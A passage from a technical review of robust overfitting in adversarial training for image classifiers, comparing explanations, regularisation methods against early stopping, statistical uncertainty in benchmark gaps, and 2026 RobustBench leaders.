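| BETA-AT, 20 | 45.27% | 45.25% | 82.11% | 81.72% |

BETA-AT nearly eliminated the late decline. With 10 steps, it matched the early-stopped baseline's robust accuracy and had 1.7 points more standard accuracy. With 20 steps, it gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.6 points of standard accuracy. The baseline was weak, though. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 scored 47.74% under the stricter AutoAttack, which is higher than any APGD score in this table.

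Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using an improper substitute for the classification error. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding 500,000 extra images largely removed the late decline even though the training attack still used a substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the claim in 2025 but leaves open how much data BETA-AT needs.

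### Which explanations can hold together

The two label accounts, the unlearnable-image account and the shared-feature account are largely compatible. According to all four, it is harmful for a network to become fully confident about attacked images that don't justify it, and softer labels should help. They differ over which images matter. Label noise affects every attacked image to some degree, while the memorisation and unlearnable-image accounts apply mainly to the hardest ones. Softening the labels of only the hard images would help to tell these accounts apart.

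BETA-AT is harder to reconcile with the label accounts. It keeps one-hot labels on attacked images, so if those labels were enough to cause robust overfitting, its networks should have overfitted too. Chengyu Dong and colleagues kept the cross-entropy attack and changed the labels, which reduced the late decline to 0.25 points. Changing either the labels or the attack was therefore enough to largely prevent overfitting. This suggests that neither is the only cause, or that both changes work by limiting how closely the network fits its training images.

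Shudong Zhang and colleagues argue in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* that most of the remedies encourage a network to give the same predictions when its inputs or weights change slightly. Temporal ensembling and AdvLC both fit this description. When the researchers added a simple penalty for inconsistent predictions to a ResNet-18, the robust generalisation gap shrank and the weight loss landscape became flatter, but a strong penalty lowered standard accuracy. Their full method uses a weight-averaged network as the teacher and gained 3.79 points over plain training under AutoAttack. Their account doesn't explain why predictions become inconsistent under plain training.

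### What happens as the attack radius changes

Several groups have found that robust overfitting is weak or absent at small radii and severe at 8/255. Both label accounts predict this, since a smaller alteration leaves the original label closer to correct. The shared-feature account also predicts it, because training at a small radius does little to make a network drop shared features. Li and Spratling's formula is consistent with it, since slope and curvature add little to the loss when δ is small. The small-loss account can explain it only with its extra condition about attack strength. Robey and colleagues' argument makes no clear prediction, because cross-entropy is the wrong objective for an attacker at any radius.

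Larger radii could separate the accounts better. Simple versions of the label accounts predict that overfitting keeps getting worse, although the guaranteed noise in Chengyu Dong and colleagues' formula eventually shrinks as the ε² term grows. Wei and colleagues predict that it eases, because a network trained at a very large radius learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. They trained and compared networks at three radii:

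| Radius | Robust, best | Robust, last | Fall | Feature sharing, best | Feature sharing, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The fall in robust accuracy shrinks, as they predict, but the networks trained at larger radii also had less robust accuracy to lose. As a share of the peak, the falls are 11%, 12% and 10%, so robust overfitting was about as severe at 16/255 as at 8/255. The loss of shared features, by contrast, shrank from 16.6 to 9.1.

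## Which methods beat an early-stopped model in a like-for-like comparison

Researchers usually test a new method with their own network, training schedule and attack, so gains from different papers are hard to compare. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-18 with each of 18 methods under one recipe. When they stopped every run early, only extra unlabelled images clearly beat plain adversarial training. Larger tests show that AWP, TRADES and weight averaging beat it too, usually by one to three points. These gains largely add up when researchers combine methods. The top network on the main leaderboard in 2026 uses generated images, SiLU and weight averaging, but its published recipe doesn't include AWP.

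### One recipe for every method

Stutz and colleagues reported the best settings they found for each method. To choose the early-stopped checkpoint, they measured accuracy under PGD-7 on 500 held-out images every fifth epoch. They then tested that checkpoint with AutoAttack on 1,000 other images. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the methods, and its last column compares each early-stopped network with the plain network, also stopped early.

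| Method | Last checkpoint | Early-stopped | Lead when both stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | +5.7 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | +1.6 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | +1.2 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | +1.1 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | +1.0 |
| Cyclic learning rate | 46.4% | 46.4% | +1.0 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | +0.6 |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | – |
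| Stronger weight decay | 41.9% | 45.2% | −0.2 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 44.5% | −0.9 |
| Weight clipping | 43.5% | 43.5% | −1.9 |

Early stopping removes most of the differences between methods. AWP beats plain training by 8.5 points at the last checkpoint but by only 1.0 when both stop early. Label noise goes from 6.6 points ahead to 0.9 behind. Weight averaging ends training well below the early-stopped plain network, but it has the highest early-stopped accuracy of any method that doesn't use extra images.

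How models rank at the last checkpoint is a poor guide to how they rank with early stopping. Stutz and colleagues split their networks into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training. With early stopping, the group that had finished worst averaged 45.6%, better than the middle group's 44.0%.

In this set-up, four methods produced networks that were at least as robust at the end of training as the early-stopped plain network: extra images, the cyclic learning rate, AutoAugment and AWP. Except with extra images, the lead was one point or less.

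### What 1,000 test images can show

If a network classifies a share p of n attacked images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.46 and n = 1,000, this is 1.6 percentage points. The error in a difference between two networks is a little smaller than this suggests, because both networks faced the same images and some images are easy or hard for both. What matters is the share d of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. When the two accuracies are close, the standard error of their difference is about

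$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The table doesn't give d, but we can estimate it roughly from Rebuffi and colleagues' three CutMix snapshots. Each was the only one to misclassify about 9% of the images, so any two disagreed on at least about 18%. Networks trained by different methods probably disagree at least as often. With d = 0.18, the standard error of a difference is 1.3 points for 1,000 images and 0.4 points for 10,000.

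The 5.7-point lead from extra images is more than four standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The next best lead, 1.6 points for weight averaging, is just over one standard error. With so many methods compared, a few would probably lead by that much by chance.

Two details of the test also favour the methods over the baseline. Choosing the best settings for each method gives it several chances to score well. Checking robustness only every fifth epoch could miss the plain network's short peak, but is less likely to miss an averaged network's peak because it lasts much longer.

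This test isn't precise enough to show whether AWP gains nothing or two points over early stopping, but it makes a gain of five points unlikely in this set-up. Tests on all 10,000 images can detect gains of about one point, and several methods beat early stopping in them. On wide residual networks, AWP gained 1.4 points when added to plain training and 3.1 when added to TRADES. Weight averaging gained between 1.1 and 1.9 points across three networks, and TRADES gained 1.1 to 1.3.

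AutoAugment shows why the larger tests matter. It led by 1.1 points on the ResNet-18, but Gowal and colleagues found that it lost 0.4 points on a WRN-28-10 with the full test set. The networks also differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but AutoAugment is not a dependable improvement.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a PreActResNet-18 trained with AWP at 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly ahead of SOVR, a 2023 method, at 49.40%. Plain early-stopped networks of this type scored between 46.5% and 48.0% in three earlier papers. This suggests that AWP gains two to three and a half points over early stopping, though the training set-ups differed.

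Small test sets remain common because AutoAttack needs a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the test images, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10, and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, for baselines as well as for its own method. With 2,500 images, the gap between two networks must be about 1.7 points to exceed two standard errors.

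### Tuning the baseline

A comparison can also be unfair when researchers tune the new method but leave the baseline at its default settings. Gowal and colleagues changed one setting at a time in plain adversarial training, always with early stopping. Their default WRN-28-10 scored 50.80% under their usual strong attacks.

| Change to plain training | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 9.6/255 in training | 51.81% | +1.01 |
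| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 51.68% | +0.88 |
| A fifth of images turned grey | 51.49% | +0.69 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 51.31% | +0.51 |
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | 50.16% | −0.64 |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | 47.49% | −3.31 |
| No weight decay | about 45.7% | −5.06 |

Several of these changes gain nearly as much as TRADES on the same network. Some of the gains are partly luck, because each is the best result from several settings. Even so, a one-point improvement over an untuned baseline is weak evidence for a new method. AWP's three-point gain with TRADES is harder to explain by an untuned baseline, especially since standard accuracy also rose.

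The "early stopping alone" baseline already includes a moderate amount of weight decay, which is an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. In the last row, removing it lowers robust accuracy by more than AWP, SiLU or averaging has typically raised it. Rice and colleagues' finding that penalties on the weights don't beat early stopping therefore applies to adding more of a regulariser that the baseline already uses.

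### Whether the gains add up

Two methods that each gain a point might do so for the same reason, and then using both would gain little more than using one. Gowal and colleagues tested TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and larger networks separately and then together, so we can compare the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains. The next table gives each gain over a plain WRN-28-10, which scored 50.80% without extra images and 58.41% with 500,000.

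| Change | Gain without extra images | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | 2.11 | 2.49 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| SiLU | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Batches of 512 images | 0.88 | – |
| More extra images in each batch | – | 0.95 |
| A better-chosen set of extra images | – | 0.71 |

(For SiLU without extra images, the paper's text gives a gain of 0.8 points, but its own results table gives 0.60.)

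The first column adds up to a predicted 56.91% for a WRN-34-20 with all five changes, and the network that Gowal and colleagues trained this way scored 56.82%. Without the change to a larger network, the second column adds up to a predicted 62.97% for a WRN-28-10, and the combined recipe reached 62.76%.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Each gain is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so a sum of five gains could easily be off by half a point. The combined recipe with extra images also used a different learning rate schedule. But if the methods' gains had mostly overlapped, the combined networks would have scored well below the predictions.

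The best combined network was a WRN-70-16, which scored 57.20% under the full AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88% with them. Under the attacks used in the table, the second figure is 65.87%, or 15.1 points above the plain WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. One can split that total into three steps:

- Adding 500,000 images to plain training gained 7.6 points.
- Changing the recipe, by using TRADES, SiLU, averaging and better handling of the extra images, gained 4.4.
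- Replacing the WRN-28-10 with the WRN-70-16 gained 3.1.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. With the full recipe and the largest network already in place, adding the extra images gained 8.7 points instead of 7.6. The images account for at least half of the total in either order.

Network size should be counted separately because it isn't a regulariser, and a larger network would improve the baseline too. Claiming that the combined recipe beats early stopping by 15 points would mean comparing a network of 267 million weights with one of 36 million. On the same WRN-34-20, without extra images, the recipe reached 56.82% and plain training reached 52.91%. That 3.9-point difference is the fairest single estimate from these experiments of the gain from better training over early stopping.

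### What each gain costs

The next table compares the methods' gains with their drawbacks. The AWP row comes from Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack, and the other rows come from Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 without the combined recipe.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Extra training time | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | +1.4 | −0.2 | Almost none | A decay rate that suits the length of the run |
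| SiLU | +0.6 | +0.8 | Little | Training settings that suit it |
| AWP | +1.4 | −0.5 | About 8% | A perturbation size within a narrow range |
| 500,000 extra images | +7.6 | +6.1 | About a third | Relevant photographs and a classifier to label them |
| WRN-46-15 | +1.9 | +1.9 | More than triple | More memory and slower predictions |

Standard accuracy varied by 1.2 points between repeated runs of the plain WRN-28-10, so the small changes in that column mean little. The gain from extra images is much larger than that variation.

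Weight averaging is the easiest choice to justify, since it adds almost no computation and several groups have measured a gain from it. SiLU needs only slightly more computation, but papers report conflicting results for it. AWP needs more careful tuning than either.

Papers rarely measure how much tuning a method needs. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) found that some of the top-performing techniques were hard to reproduce exactly, which suggests that their gains depend on details of the training set-up. It also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

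### The leading networks in 2026

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much standard accuracy robust networks lose, counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026. The table shows four of the top five, leaving out the second-place model, which is a modified copy of the leader.

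| Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which adopts the recipe behind the fourth, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. That recipe combines generated images with TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and mild label smoothing, so it uses all but flatness penalties among the four kinds of method proposed against robust overfitting.

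The recipe's success doesn't prove that every part of it helps. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the network size and the number and quality of the images, but they always used SiLU and weight averaging. The recipe doesn't include AWP, which might still help, but a large gain seems unlikely because AWP had no consistent effect in the earlier test with a million synthetic images.

Extra or generated images account for most of the gap between the leading entries and the rest. The best CIFAR-10 entry that uses neither scores 58.09%, though Rebuffi and colleagues' unlisted CutMix network reached 60.07%.

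Comparing entries that use the same network and only the original images shows more clearly what training methods have contributed. On WRN-34-10, RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08%, TRADES with AWP at 56.17%, and the best entry, from 2022, at 58.04%. Training methods have therefore gained about five points over TRADES, which already used early stopping.

On CIFAR-100, the top entry on RobustBench is again a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images, at 42.66%. AWP appears further down, added to a method called learnable boundary guided training. The version with AWP scores 31.20% on a WRN-34-10, and the version without it scores 29.33%. The version without AWP was trained with a very slightly smaller radius, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

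Small gains under AutoAttack can disappear under an attack adapted to the method, as happened with the second-placed CIFAR-10 network. It uses MeanSparse, which changes a network's activation functions after training. MeanSparse raised the leader's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28% and RaWRN-70-16's from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack adapted to the change cut these scores to 73.10% and 68.94%, both below the original networks' scores.

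### How far more data can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse images raise B and E. With good images, the best use of a larger compute budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

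The formula implied that the previous leader was too large for its amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same compute to train a smaller network, the WRN-82-8, on more images. It has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it beat the older network by 0.9 points. The comparison is not like-for-like in data, because the smaller network had six times as many distinct generated images.

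The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance on attacked images would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the leading model, so more data and compute alone will not be enough.

Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the leader got wrong. After combining their answers with GPT-4's, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some looked like a different class. Without those 727 images, the leader's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The study is small and the judges knew its purpose, but it suggests that an attack of 8/255 can change what an image shows. This gives some support to the label-noise account of robust overfitting. However, these attacks targeted an unusually robust network, and attacks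 on weaker networks may change images less.

Distilling a leading network into a smaller one isn't a dependable way to avoid these drawbacks, because a more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a more robust student. Early stopping matters for the teacher too. When Lee and Chung trained a network to learn from an earlier run of the same design, using the best checkpoint as the teacher reduced the late decline in robustness, while using the last checkpoint made it worse.

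### Transformers and larger datasets

Vision transformers used to trail wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, and the best one on RobustBench, an XCiT-L12, has 57.58% robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reversed the ranking in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by training transformers on 50 million generated images with TRADES and weight averaging. Their largest network, a ViT-L/2 that isn't on the leaderboard, reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% standard accuracy after 10,000 epochs.

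Much of that lead comes from longer training. After 2,000 epochs, the ViT-L/2 scored 72.17%. The smaller ViT-B/2 scored 71.31%, and a WRN-70-16 scored 70.69% when trained with the same images, batch size and number of epochs as the ViT-B/2. That 0.6-point difference is within two standard errors, but the ViT-B/2 had less than a third as many weights as the WRN-70-16.

Juntao Wu and colleagues tested the last checkpoint instead of stopping early, and robust accuracy still rose with longer training, from 71.31% at 2,000 epochs to 72.52% at 6,000 for the ViT-B/2. But in plain training without extra images, going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, even with early stopping.

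They also varied the share of generated images in each batch. These figures are for a ViT-B/2 after 1,000 epochs, under PGD-40:

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first row shows the final checkpoint of a very long run on 50,000 images, which was probably well past its peak. An early-stopped version might have scored higher, so the 17-point gain may overstate the advantage over early stopping. The last row is more surprising, because leaving out the original photographs barely lowered the score. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a residual network only on generated images, and it reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

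The findings of two ImageNet papers concern the network and its training scheme, so they don't show which regulariser would beat early stopping on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared transformers with ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. Replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions significantly improved robustness, as did changes to the training scheme. The benefit was even greater against kinds of attack that the networks had not trained on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes strong ImageNet results partly to larger networks.

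*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) found that larger language models need fewer examples but more computation in adversarial training. This result does not show whether their robustness also declines late in a run.
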